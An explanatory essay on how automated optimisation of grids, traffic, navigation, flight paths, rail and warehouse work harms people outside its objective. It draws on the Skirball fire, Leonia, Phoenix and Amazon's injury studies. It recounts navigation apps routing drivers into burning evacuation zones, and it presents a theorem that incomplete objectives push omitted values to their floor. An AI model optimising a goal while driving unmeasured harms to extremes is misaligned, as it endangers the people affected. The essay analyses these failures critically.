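# Automated Optimisation of Energy, Traffic and Logistics Systems and the Collateral Harm It Can Cause

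## How energy, traffic and logistics systems are optimised

Automated optimisation of infrastructure means using software to decide repeatedly how a physical network should run, such as which power stations generate, how long a traffic light stays green and which van carries which parcel. Grid companies have done this with computers for decades. Road authorities, railways, air traffic services and delivery firms do it to varying degrees. It can cause harm even when nobody attacks the system and the software works as designed, because the calculation may leave out the people who are harmed.

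An *optimiser* is software that chooses actions to minimise or maximise a stated quantity, such as cost or delay. That quantity is the *objective*. A *constraint* is a limit that the optimiser's solution must stay within, even if this worsens the objective. *Collateral harm* is harm to people or systems that nobody meant the optimiser to affect or told it to protect. *Human tolerance* is the most delay, heat, noise, workload or risk that people can bear or have accepted, whether or not anyone has written it down. Examples include how long a frail pedestrian can stand at a kerb and how many aircraft a controller can follow at once. An optimiser reliably stays within a tolerance only if someone has made it a constraint or added a penalty for exceeding it to the objective.

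### One turn of the control cycle

These systems measure, forecast, choose and act in a repeating loop. A well-documented example is the loop at PJM, the company that operates the grid and wholesale power market in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 US states. *EMS* (Shah, 2024), a briefing for a PJM task force, gives the timing of each step.

Readings from power stations and lines reach the control room about every three seconds. Some are noisy or missing, so once a minute a program called a state estimator works out the most plausible state of the whole grid. Every five minutes, a neural network (software that has learned patterns from past data) updates its forecast of demand for the next six hours. A solver also runs every five minutes, using the estimate and the forecast. It minimises total production cost, in the simpler of the two forms of the objective that Chen (2024) gave in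 a public lecture on PJM's markets. Generation must match demand, there must be enough spare capacity in reserve, no line can carry more than its limit, and no station can be required to change output faster than its machinery allows.

The solver takes about a minute and a half, and the result appears on screen 20 to 30 seconds later. A human dispatcher reviews it for two to two and a half minutes, and approval takes three seconds. A second program then sends each station its new target within about ten seconds. The stations raise or lower their output, the flows on the lines shift, and the next readings come in.

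The dispatch plan is based on grid data that is, on average, five minutes old. If a large station fails at a bad moment, Shah estimates that the dispatch will take 10 to 15 minutes to reflect it. Until then, a controller that recalculates every two seconds slightly raises or lowers the output of some stations, and dispatchers can call on the reserves.

Every such loop also has a deadline. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), a paper written with grid, rail and air traffic operators, calls it the last time to decide. This is the moment by which the effect must occur, minus the time the action takes to work. Say an overloaded line will heat up and disconnect itself in 20 minutes, and a power station needs 12 minutes to change its output. The operator then has 8 minutes to choose, which is enough for one attempt on a five-minute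 cycle.

### Economic dispatch and the N-1 rule

*Economic dispatch* is the choice of which power stations run and how much power each produces. The US Energy Policy Act of 2005, as quoted by the U.S. Department of Energy, defines it as producing energy "at the lowest cost to reliably serve consumers" within the limits of the equipment. Grid operators define "reliably" precisely through the N-1 rule, which requires a system of N elements to stay within its limits after the loss of any one of them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation sets the rule for North America, and the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) makes it law in the European Union.

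In the university lecture *Secure Power System Operation*, Kekatos teaches the rule with a double-circuit line and a 400 MW limit. The following example adds invented prices. A city needs 1,000 MW. A remote station can supply up to 700 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, over two parallel circuits that can each carry 400 MW. A local station can supply the rest at $50 per megawatt-hour. The cheapest plan takes 700 MW from the remote station and 300 MW from the local one, for $29,000 an hour. Each circuit then carries 350 MW, which is within its limit. If a tree touches one circuit and trips it, the other has to carry all 700 MW and trips as well.

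The N-1 rule forbids that plan. It limits the remote station to 400 MW, so that either circuit alone could carry its full output, and the local station makes the other 600 MW. This raises the bill to $38,000 an hour. The extra $9,000 pays for a *safety margin*, the distance between the normal operating point and the point at which something fails. On most days, the margin has no visible benefit. The limit also has a *shadow price*, which is how much the objective would improve if the constraint were relaxed by one unit. If each circuit could carry one more megawatt, a megawatt-hour from the remote station at $20 would replace one from the local station at $50, so the shadow price is $30 per megawatt-hour.

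On a real network the flow from a lost line spreads over many others. Engineers approximate the new flow on line *l* after the loss of line *k* as

f′(l) = f(l) + d(l,k) × f(k)

where f is the flow before the loss and d is a fixed fraction that depends on the layout of the grid. (In the example above d is 1, since there is only one other path.) A grid with thousands of lines has millions of such conditions, too many to hand to the solver at once. Kekatos describes the usual shortcut: solve the problem without them, test the answer against each failure, add only the conditions that matter, and solve again until the answer passes. The testing never stops. Li and Hedman (2019), in *Enhanced Energy Management System with Corrective Transmission Switching Strategy*, put the number of failures that California's grid operator simulated at about 2,200 every five minutes. Engineers specify those failures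 in advance, so a combination that nobody put on the list goes untested.

### Traffic lights and deliveries

At a crossroads, detectors in the road count vehicles, and a program estimates arrivals over the next minute or two and divides a signal cycle of, say, 90 seconds between the two roads. A common objective is to minimise total vehicle delay. If vehicles arrive evenly at rate q, face a red light for r seconds and drive off at rate s once it turns green, each approach accumulates q r² / [2(1 − q/s)] vehicle-seconds of delay per cycle.

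Suppose a main road brings 1,200 vehicles an hour to a junction and can discharge 3,600 an hour on green, a side road brings 300 and can discharge 1,800, and switching between them loses 10 seconds per cycle. Average delay falls as the side road's green is shortened, down to the 15 seconds needed to clear its queue, when the average driver waits 11.7 seconds. But pedestrians cross the main road during the same green. If a slow walker needs 20 seconds, the best setting for vehicles leaves that person in the carriageway when the main road's light changes, and the objective doesn't reflect this because it counts only drivers' delay. Requiring a green of at least 20 seconds fixes the problem and raises the average driver's wait by only 0.8 seconds, to 12.5, but someone has to know to include that constraint.

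Assigning vehicles to deliveries is a matching problem. Suppose van A is 5 minutes from order X and 8 from order Y, while van B is 6 minutes from X and 20 from Y. A dispatcher who sends the nearest van to each order as it comes in gives X to van A and leaves van B a 20-minute drive, for a total of 25 minutes. Swapping the vans gives the best total, 14 minutes. The customer at X waits one minute longer, but the customer at Y waits twelve minutes less. Ten vans and ten orders can be paired in 3.6 million ways, and real fleets must also meet load limits, delivery windows and legal driving hours. Parcel scans and vehicle positions provide the feedback for updating the plan. The physical response includes whatever the driver has to do to keep up with the plan.

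### Rules, solvers, learned controllers and agents

The software that makes these choices comes in several kinds, and accounts of accidents often blur them.

A fixed rule links a condition to an action, such as sending the nearest van or giving the main road 60 seconds on weekday mornings. A mathematical solver takes an explicit objective and a list of constraints and searches for the best solution, or for one within a set tolerance of the best. Engineers can read the list and see which constraint is keeping the cost high. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation rather than from hand-written rules, so there may be no list to read, and the limits have to come from the training or from a separate check on its output. A language-model agent, which is a newer method, connects the kind of text-predicting model used in chatbots to tools so that it can carry out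 a task in several steps from instructions in ordinary words.

Many systems combine machine learning with conventional optimisation. PJM's neural network only forecasts demand, and a conventional solver chooses the dispatch. It would therefore be wrong to say that "AI dispatched the grid", though a bad forecast would still produce a bad dispatch.

The type of software does not determine whether it advises or acts. A simple rule can open a circuit breaker without human involvement, while a very sophisticated model may only display a suggestion. PJM's arrangement falls between these, since a person approves each solution and machines carry it out. It is questionable how many errors a dispatcher can catch in two and a half minutes.

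### What operators use in 2026

On power grids, solvers make the routine decisions, and machine learning mostly supplies their inputs. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, switched on a new market system on December 5, 2025. Every five minutes, its solver now works out whether each available megawatt is worth more as energy or as reserve (Drake, 2026, *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program*). ERCOT's white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents machine learning as a source of better forecasts and of recommendations to operators. Electricity utilities use AI in much the same way, to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why, and this holds back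 wider use.

Some tools carry out their decisions automatically. Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, has one that works out how much balancing energy the grid needs, then picks the cheapest offers and activates them. Operators regularly check the results. Swissgrid calls it an AI tool, but standard solvers can also pick the cheapest sufficient set of offers, so it may not be a learned controller.

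For harder choices, such as rerouting power around an overloaded line, software usually only advises. Engineers mostly test options by hand in a simulator, as Mussi and colleagues describe. The Dutch grid company TenneT has gone further with a tool that recommends changes to how lines connect at substations but does not carry them out. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes such changes as a cheap and underused way to relieve congestion. Tools of this type remain in "assistance mode" in control rooms, according to *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a study from Delft University of Technology. Great Britain's system operator, NESO, also found that comparable tools were used only in test environments or for limited control-room support.

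Language models are further from controlling grid equipment. ISON's *AI in Power Systems* (2024), a brief from a network of system operators, describes assistants that answer staff questions about policies and desk procedures. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are testing more ambitious tools, intended to support human oversight, in a replica control centre. According to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, the research projects that the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026 include a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution networks. The award is for research, so it isn't evidence that an agent runs a grid.

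On the railways, skilled staff in control centres reschedule trains when something goes wrong. Mussi and colleagues report that rail operators are exploring both joint human-AI decisions and systems that would detect a problem, choose a response and carry it out, with supervisors adjusting the settings afterwards. In air traffic control, supervisors alone decide when to split or merge the sectors of airspace that controllers watch, and they have no integrated tool to help them. Mussi and colleagues note that one person typically makes the final decision.

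Traffic signals have long changed without a human in the loop. Many run on fixed timetables. Others use traffic-responsive systems such as SCATS, which began in Sydney in the 1970s, and its British counterpart SCOOT. Both adjust timings directly, using formulas that engineers wrote. Large delivery firms have also long used routing solvers. In the 2010s, UPS introduced one called ORION, which computes an order of stops for the driver to follow. Researchers testing learned controllers in these fields have tried bolder methods than those in service.

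### What optimisation has gained

The savings are large. The Western Energy Imbalance Market lets grid operators across the western United States trade power in real time through a shared dispatch. California ISO's *Western Energy Imbalance Market Surpasses $8 Billion in Total Benefits Since Inception* (2026) puts the benefit to participants at $1.62 billion in 2025 and $8.24 billion since the launch in 2014. These are the market operator's own estimates, and they depend on comparing the actual dispatch with a hypothetical one. Part of the benefit also comes from pooling resources, rather than from optimising how they are used. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong for there to be no gain.

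Early evidence from Texas concerns congestion. Drake reports that fewer transmission limits were active or binding after the new system started than in the month before. That comparison relies on a single November, so it cannot separate the software's effect from the season's. ERCOT (2025) announced a saving of more than $1 billion a year at the launch, but this was a projection. Results for newer AI tools are more mixed. In *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, modelled one very cold week in Europe. In the model, software that reduced heating and cooling in large buildings cut average costs by around 10 percent and more than doubled energy reserves, while automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

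Emissions often fall along with cost, because wind and solar stations burn no fuel and a cost-minimising dispatch uses them first. On February 7, 2026, solar power reached a record 61.64 percent share in ERCOT's system. A grid with so much variable supply needs frequent re-dispatch to stay balanced. Where coal is cheaper than gas and carbon has no price, however, minimising cost means burning more coal, which raises emissions.

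### How infrastructures depend on one another

An optimiser's constraints normally cover only its own system, but its effects can spread to other systems through *coupling*, a dependence that lets the state of one system change the state of another. *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) provides the standard classification, with four kinds of coupling that can overlap. Penn State World Campus reprints the paper's definitions and examples.

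A physical dependence passes material from one system to another. For example, a coal-fired power station needs the railway to bring its coal, and the railway needs electricity. A scheduler that held back coal trains as low-priority freight could in time threaten the railway's own power supply. A cyber dependence passes information, such as the data a grid's computerised control systems receive over communication links. If PJM's telemetry stopped, its solver would continue to optimise using outdated data about the grid.

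Systems can be geographically dependent without exchanging anything. Rinaldi and colleagues describe a bridge with a power line and a fibre-optic cable slung beneath it. Road traffic does not affect the cable and the cable does not affect the power line, but damage to the bridge can disable all three at once. An N-1 study that counts only the power line would miss the simultaneous loss of communications.

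Logical dependence covers everything else. In their example, cheap petrol leads more holidaymakers to drive, which congests the roads. This link depends on human decisions. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, argue that analysts rarely include logical dependence in their assessments and have left it in a catch-all category of "human factors". Studying it takes economic and behavioural data that an engineering model of pipes, wires or tracks does not contain.

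## What happens to people the objective does not count

An optimiser gives no weight to anything that its objective and constraints leave out. If making a street slightly noisier saves a cent, the cheapest plan includes the noise. Each further increase that saves money is also included, until a physical limit or a person stops it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them.

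An optimiser often pushes what its objective omits to an extreme, but only when there is a trade-off with something the objective counts. A routing objective omits the colour of the trucks, for example, but the optimiser does not push colour to an extreme because colour does not affect the cost of driving. Two online essays suggest that extremes are less common than people assume. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that they are a less obvious result when a system only has to bring variables to plausible values, and *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that they are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly. Both points are reasonable for AI in general but less reassuring for routing and dispatch software, which does minimise a cost and ordinarily uses solvers that treat their data as exact, whether or not they are.

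### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) expresses the idea mathematically. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, each measured by a number, and the person's utility U rises with every attribute. A resource function C also rises with every attribute but must not exceed zero, so once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only J of the L attributes, and the machine keeps improving that objective for as long as it can.

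If the machine settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. Suppose one were still above its floor. The machine could then raise its objective by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resource to increase a counted one, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. The main theorem gives two conditions under which the machine will eventually push the person's utility below a given level, however low. First, the feasible states with at least that much utility must form a compact set, which loosely means that going far enough in any direction leads somewhere impossible or unacceptable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. Compactness is both necessary and sufficient for the guarantee to cover every incomplete objective.

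Their example is a system that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares may not add up to more than 100. This illustration uses invented starting values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, which total 16, and a floor of zero. An optimiser that counts only the first two attributes shifts resources towards them. Along the way it can pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, which total 20, the best result possible, and anyone who reviewed the project at that point would have called it a success. It finishes at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, which total 14.1, less than at the start.

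The result depends on the assumptions:

- The attributes must compete for something. If the quieter truck is also the cheaper one, cutting costs cuts noise.
- The floor must be low. If a street can physically take only ten trucks a night, the worst case is mild, and cheap deliveries may outweigh it.
- Something like diminishing returns must hold. If utility and the resource limit are both plain sums, each unit of quiet buys a unit of speed worth exactly as much, and the machine can trade for ever at no loss.
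- The machine must carry on to the end. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works that discuss limiting optimisation power for this reason.

Another assumption in the model, that the person who writes the objective is the one who suffers from what it omits, fits infrastructure badly. If a railway company writes the objective, a child waiting at a level crossing may suffer from what it omits while the company may be entirely happy with the outcome.

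Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the machine to hold every attribute the objective omits at its present value. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, but someone has to know which attributes to hold. The second is for the person to keep revising the objective, which works only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

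### A hundred trucks

Suppose a depot sends out 100 trucks a night, and each costs €10 to run along a residential street or €12 on the motorway. An optimiser that minimises only running costs sends all 100 along the street, because each truck moved there saves €2. A human dispatcher might stop at 60 or 70 out of habit or embarrassment.

The city can add a noise penalty to the objective or limit noise with a constraint. The last column of the table shows what happens if a new toll later raises the motorway cost to €14.

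| Rule | Trucks on the street | Running cost, excluding charges | Trucks on the street after the toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | €1,000 | 100 |
| Noise charge of €1 per truck | 100 | €1,000 | 100 |
| Noise charge of €3 per truck | 0 | €1,200 | 100 |
| Cap of 20 trucks | 20 | €1,160 | 20 |

The €1 charge raises the depot's bill but moves no trucks, because the street then costs €11, still less than the motorway. At €3 the street costs €13 and every truck moves to the motorway. No flat charge reliably leaves 20 trucks on the street, because at exactly €2 every split between the two routes costs the same and the solver may return any of them. The cap gives exactly 20, with a shadow price of €2 per truck.

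A penalty sets a price on the harm and lets the solver determine the amount, while a constraint limits the amount directly and its implied price varies with circumstances. Where people have a definite tolerance, such as a number of trucks they can sleep through, the constraint seems clearly better. After the toll, the constraint still holds and its shadow price rises to €4, but the €3 charge stops working even though nobody has changed it.

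But if the motorway closes, a cap leaves 80 trucks with no permitted route, and some may be carrying medicine. A charge would let them through. One compromise is a charge that rises with traffic. If the first truck pays 10 cents, the second 20 cents and so on, the twentieth pays €2 and the twenty-first would pay €2.10, which is more than it saves. A limit on one street also protects only that street. If a parallel residential road costs €11, the other 80 trucks use it instead of the motorway.

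### Navigation apps in back streets and fire zones

A navigation app solves a similar problem for each driver separately. KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) describes proprietary algorithms that weigh speed, distance, traffic and a preference for main roads over small streets. Waze, a Google-owned app, put a very high priority on shorter trips and a lower one on keeping to main roads. The residents' interest therefore counted indirectly, through the preference for main roads, but with a low weight, similar to the €1 charge.

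Leonia, New Jersey, is a town of 1.6 square miles near the George Washington Bridge into New York. According to BTPM's *New Jersey Town Restricts Streets From Commuters To Stop Waze Traffic Nightmare* (2018), the mayor said that rush-hour traffic used to be about 4,000 vehicles, but that once navigation apps were common, it reached 12,000 when there was a hold-up at the bridge. One resident said she had spent 10 or 15 minutes trying to back out of her driveway. The mayor worried about distracted drivers on side streets while children walked to school.

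Waze replied that spreading congestion over big and small roads was a problem that "existed long before GPS apps". A spokesman for Los Angeles's transport department gave this some support, telling New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) that he couldn't name any one reason for the growth in cut-through traffic there.

Simulations disagree about where navigation apps send traffic. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) fed routes from several commercial services into models of Florence, Milan and Rome. As more drivers followed the recommendations, traffic moved towards the major roads. Between zero and full adoption, the share of carbon dioxide emitted on high-capacity roads rose from 18 to 36 percent in Florence, from 10 to 26 percent in Milan and from 26 to 34 percent in Rome. Leonia complained of roughly the opposite,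 but its trouble came when the bridge jammed. The researchers requested routes for typical traffic, which leaves out accidents, and could not include Waze. In another model, *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility* (2017), growing app use moves cars off a crowded freeway and on to arterial roads not designed for them. Apps do not necessarily fill back streets, but they plausibly do when the main road stops moving, which is also when there are the most cars to divert.

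In January 2018 Leonia closed 60 streets to non-residents at peak times, with a possible $200 fine. The mayor said the apps would drop a street only if it appeared as restricted. Traffic went back to the main roads, but a lawyer who sued argued that it was also going to neighbouring towns. Later that year a judge struck the ordinance down because the town lacked the state's permission, as the Associated Press reported in *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers*. The Los Angeles council instead approved a pilot under which the city would share data with app developers only if they accepted restrictions on certain streets, according to 10News' *Waze restricted due to buildup of side street traffic in Los Angeles*.

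Google has since shown that changing the objective is feasible. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports an experiment in ten US cities in which Google Maps added a penalty to roughly 100 congested road segments per city. It diverted trips only to alternatives with similar travel times and road types, so the design combined a penalty with something close to a constraint. Fewer than 2 percent of trips changed. Speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2 percent, and fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5 to 1 percent. The experiment measured speeds, fuel and emissions, but not the opinions of people living beside the alternative roads.

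A worse omission came to light in December 2017, when the Skirball fire closed part of Interstate 405 in Los Angeles and thousands of drivers looked for another route through the hills. Police warned that apps had routed some of them into neighbourhoods that were burning and under evacuation orders. Koretz (2017) wrote in a city council motion dated December 8 that the open roads were full and that the apps recommended streets inside evacuation areas "because the data indicated there was no traffic".

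The evacuation emptied the streets near the fire, and the app's objective favours empty streets, so the danger made the route score better. If the fire had not affected traffic, an app that ignored it would have sent people towards it only by chance.

KPCC said that nobody may have sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone. City officials said reports of closures passed through several checks before reaching Waze. Waze told Carrier Management (2017) that it had marked about 150 road segments as closed but had struggled to keep up with the fire. None of these accounts mentions an injury to a driver who followed such a route, and none attributes the routing to machine learning. Koretz's motion asked the fire and transport departments to report on working with app developers. The obvious fix is a hard constraint that keeps through traffic out of an evacuation zone, but it works only if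 somebody sends the apps the boundary in time.

### Flight paths over Phoenix

Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US airspace, designed the new flight paths at Phoenix Sky Harbor airport, not an optimiser. They did so after Congress told the agency to modernise air traffic control. Computers modelled the noise. The case is relevant because the process had the same structure as automated optimisation and a court examined it closely.

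For years the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) routed Phoenix flights over industrial and agricultural land. The city zoned around those routes and spent hundreds of millions of dollars buying or insulating the worst-affected homes. On September 18, 2014, the FAA switched to satellite-guided routes, which let successive aircraft follow nearly the same path. One route passed over a major avenue, parks and historic neighbourhoods where only propeller aircraft had flown before. Traffic there was expected to rise by 300 percent, with jets making up 85 percent of the increase. These figures come from the federal appeals court judgment in *City of Phoenix, Arizona v. Michael P. Huerta and Federal Aviation Administration* (D.C. Circuit, 2017).

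In two weeks the airport received more noise complaints than in the whole previous year. People reported rattling windows and broken sleep. The city claimed that 40,000 more residents would hear noise loud enough to disrupt speech.

The FAA's noise model had predicted a "potentially controversial" increase in noise in two areas containing 25 historic properties and 19 public parks. But the predicted levels were not significant under the agency's criteria, so it exempted the routes from further environmental review. A limit set too high has a shadow price of zero and protects nobody, which is a weakness of constraints that the truck example does not show.

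After receiving many complaints, the agency said that aircraft had been straying from the routes and promised to look for improvements. It refused to restore the old paths, saying this would require many linked changes to control systems and new safety reviews. Its regional administrator admitted that the agency hadn't expected such a large impact. A working group then re-examined the routes, but its stated objectives did not include reducing noise, and the city was not a member.

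Phoenix proposed returning to the original flight paths while keeping satellite guidance, which it said would cost airlines $700,000 a year in extra fuel, or $17.50 for each of the 40,000 residents. The fuel and population figures are the city's, and there may be costs besides fuel, but someone should have had to argue that the quiet was worth less than that. The FAA did not address the proposal in its replies.

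On August 29, 2017, the court found the FAA's approval arbitrary and capricious because the agency had consulted only junior airport staff, told local citizens nothing beforehand and departed from its past practice without explanation. In Boston, Atlanta and other places, it had treated a rise of five decibels in moderately quiet areas as likely to be highly controversial. The judges cancelled the order and sent the matter back to the agency. One judge dissented because the petitions came more than half a year late, and took no position on the merits. The D.C. Circuit (2018) later limited the ruling to departure routes, and the FAA's *Memorandum Regarding Implementation of Court Order* (2018) records an agreement with the city and the neighbourhoods on carrying out the ruling.

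The court required the agency to consult the people affected and to justify its conclusions, but did not set a maximum noise level. These requirements constrain how the agency chooses an objective.

### Freight trains across the road

US railroads save money by running longer trains, which move the same freight with fewer crews and locomotives, as Transport Topics' *Long Trains Pose Derailment Danger, Report Says* (2024) explains. Average train length grew by about a quarter between 2008 and 2017, and by 2021 some trains were almost 14,000 feet long. Managers decided to run longer trains. Railroads do use software to model the forces within a train, but that is not evidence that software set the length.

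The main source on the effects of long freight trains on the public is the National Academies' *Long Freight Trains* (2024), a study by a committee of US experts. According to the study, a one-mile train travelling at 20 miles per hour blocks a crossing for three minutes, and a two-mile train blocks it for six. Railroads defend long trains on roughly these grounds, since two one-mile trains block the crossing for the same total time as one two-mile train.

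Total blocked time is the wrong measure, however. If cars arrive evenly, the same number meet a train in both cases, but their average wait doubles from a minute and a half with the short trains to three minutes with the long one. The long train is even worse for anyone with a deadline. If an ambulance can lose no more than four minutes, neither short train will hold it up for that long, but the long one will if the ambulance arrives in the first two minutes.

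Real blockages often last far longer, because trains stop. A consultant to the committee monitored seven crossings in Houston and three in Jacksonville with sensors in the summer of 2023. Houston had 11,700 blockages in three months. Twenty percent of them lasted longer than ten minutes, which is three or four per crossing per day. Jacksonville had 3,440 blockages, and 6 percent lasted that long. The committee picked crossings near rail yards, so these are not typical, and the sensors couldn't measure how much of the problem came from train length.

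In Bensenville, Illinois, the fire chief said that blocked rail crossings had forced fire engines to take a detour that added 8 to 12 minutes. The village built a second fire station on the other side of the tracks. In Hammond, Indiana, where a stopped train can cover five or six intersections, pupils climbed between and under the wagons to get to school.

The railroads say that fewer trains should mean fewer blockages. Union Pacific told the committee that it had found no correlation between train length, the duration of blockages and the notifications it receives. The industry's trade association told Railway Age, in *TRB Releases Long-Train ‘Consensus Study’*, that the study "has several shortcomings". The evidence is thin, and the committee could not confirm that longer trains make blockages more frequent or longer overall. It concluded only that longer trains may be making blockages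 worse in some places.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody has to count blockages properly. Federal regulators required one merged railroad, CPKC, to report those caused by its extra traffic around Chicago. It reported none near Bensenville, apparently because its method excluded track that a commuter agency owned, even though CPKC trains used it.

Ohio law constrained train length by forbidding trains to block a road for more than five minutes, which at 20 miles per hour allows a train of about 8,800 feet. The railroad CSX challenged the law after the state charged it with violations, and in 2022 the Ohio Supreme Court held that only the federal government could regulate the matter. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024. Yet no federal agency has a mandate to regulate blockages, according to the National Academies' *Why Experts Are Calling on Congress and Agencies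 to Improve Rail Safety*. The remaining remedies are mostly bridges and underpasses. Congress provides more than $500 million a year in grants for these, so the public pays for much of the construction while the railroads keep the savings from longer trains.

### Are these just political trade-offs?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that optimisation has failed anywhere. Someone has to live under the flight path, public roads are open to people from other towns, and cheap freight benefits millions who never see a blocked crossing. Economists have long called costs that fall on outsiders *externalities*. On this view, the dispute is about whose interests should count, and the optimiser is a distraction.

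This seems mostly right for the trains. The railroads know about the crossings, and a better solver would not change their incentives. The theorem doesn't describe their case either, because it predicts a loss for whoever sets the objective, and the railroads haven't suffered one. Phoenix is more mixed. Accepting more noise to save fuel is a political choice, but someone has to compare the two to make that choice, and the FAA's administrator said the agency had not foreseen the impact.

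The objection fails for the Skirball fire because nobody wanted faster trips through burning neighbourhoods. The app companies gained nothing from them, and the people at risk were the users the apps were supposed to serve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a similar situation, in which an incomplete objective harms the person it was written for. A fair test is whether those who set the objective would have changed it on seeing the result. If so, they made a specification error, and if not, they have a political disagreement with the people harmed.

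Even in political cases, automation makes decisions harder to contest. Leonia's traffic tripled almost overnight, by the mayor's account, but the town took much longer to respond, and a court then struck down its response. Residents also have no hearing to attend when an app recalculates its routes, as opponents of a road scheme do.

Better drafting cannot settle everything in advance either. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares objectives to commercial contracts, which are routinely incomplete because nobody can foresee and write down every case. The parties to a contract plan to renegotiate or leave the gaps for a court to fill. Phoenix had a court willing to fill the gap. For blocked crossings, the courts removed the states' power to do so, and Congress has not given that power to anyone else.

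## When the limit is what people can bear

A power line comes with a rating, but somebody has to measure how often a worker's back can bend in a shift or how hot a bedroom can safely get. In the best-documented case, Amazon's own staff measured a human limit of this kind.

### Amazon's limit of 1,940 picks

In Amazon's robotic warehouses, wheeled robots carry shelving units, called pods, to fixed workstations. A worker called a picker takes out the required item, and the next pod often arrives immediately. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) describes how warehouse managers set targets for this kind of work and compare them with data from each worker's handheld device.

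Around 2021 an Amazon team began Project Elderwand, a study of how repeated picking affects the lower back. The main public source on it is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee (HELP) under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. The team compared the cumulative compression on pickers' lower backs with a proposed threshold. It concluded that risk passes the recommended level between 1,690 and 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, and chose 1,940 as the limit, or about 216 an hour after allowing for an hour of breaks. The average picker made 2,398 picks per shift, and at some sites the figure could exceed 3,000.

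Back-injury risk rises gradually rather than starting at the 1,940-pick limit. The team put the increase at 0.7 to 0.9 percent for every extra 100 items. It also estimated that the limit would cut the risk of musculoskeletal injuries (those to muscles, nerves and tendons) by 19.1 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile, because at the first rate, going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 would lower the risk by only 3 or 4 percent. The cut in picks is itself 19.1 percent, so the team may simply have assumed that injuries fall in proportion to repetitions. The committee also did not know how Amazon had set the compression threshold.

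The team proposed enforcing the limit in software. Amazon already had a program that paused workers' screens once an hour and suggested 30 seconds of stretching or breathing exercises. The new version would track each picker's pace and stop assigning work to anyone going faster than 1,940 picks a shift until they had taken a break. At the average pace, a picker reaches 1,940 after about seven and a quarter hours of work, so the software would have had to add roughly an hour and three quarters of rest. A warehouse would have needed about 24 percent more shifts to pick the same number of items.

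Elderwand warned of "a huge operational impact" if 25 sites started at once, so it proposed a small preliminary trial. The trial would measure disruption to operations and any bad effects on workers or customers, but its sample was too small to show whether injuries fell. Amazon says the trial showed that the intervention was ineffective. A company witness in a Washington State case testified that it was ineffective because the software sampled people's work in a way that could not enforce the limit. If so, the trial did not test whether the limit protects workers' backs.

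Amazon did not adopt the limit. It kept the optional 30-second breaks even though, according to an internal document, they had not reduced recordable musculoskeletal injuries. Four workers told the committee that they were expected to pick at least 350 items an hour.

Amazon did use its software to reduce physical strain in another way. It says its algorithms now direct workers to pick and stow items between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this reduced cumulative forces on the lower back by an average of 5 percent. That is a real gain, but if load rises in proportion to picks, it is about a quarter of what the limit would have achieved.

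### Project Soteria

While Elderwand concerned one job and one part of the body, Project Soteria, which began in 2020, looked for the causes of injuries across Amazon's warehouses. Injury rates had fallen 40 percent below 2019 levels early in the pandemic, and the company wanted to know why. The team analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. Its 42 variables included work rate, weight lifted, customer demand, injury history and disciplinary write-ups.

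Faster work and discipline were both associated with more injuries. At some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for being slow. The researchers suspected that stress and fear of dismissal contributed. Every 15 extra hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15 percent lower likelihood of reporting an injury.

Amazon paused speed-related discipline in March 2020. The Soteria team recommended keeping the pause and giving workers more time off. Senior leaders rejected both proposals and asked for measures that would not reduce productivity or delay deliveries. So in its August 2020 report, the team looked for policies that would maximise work rates while keeping the likelihood of injury below a threshold.

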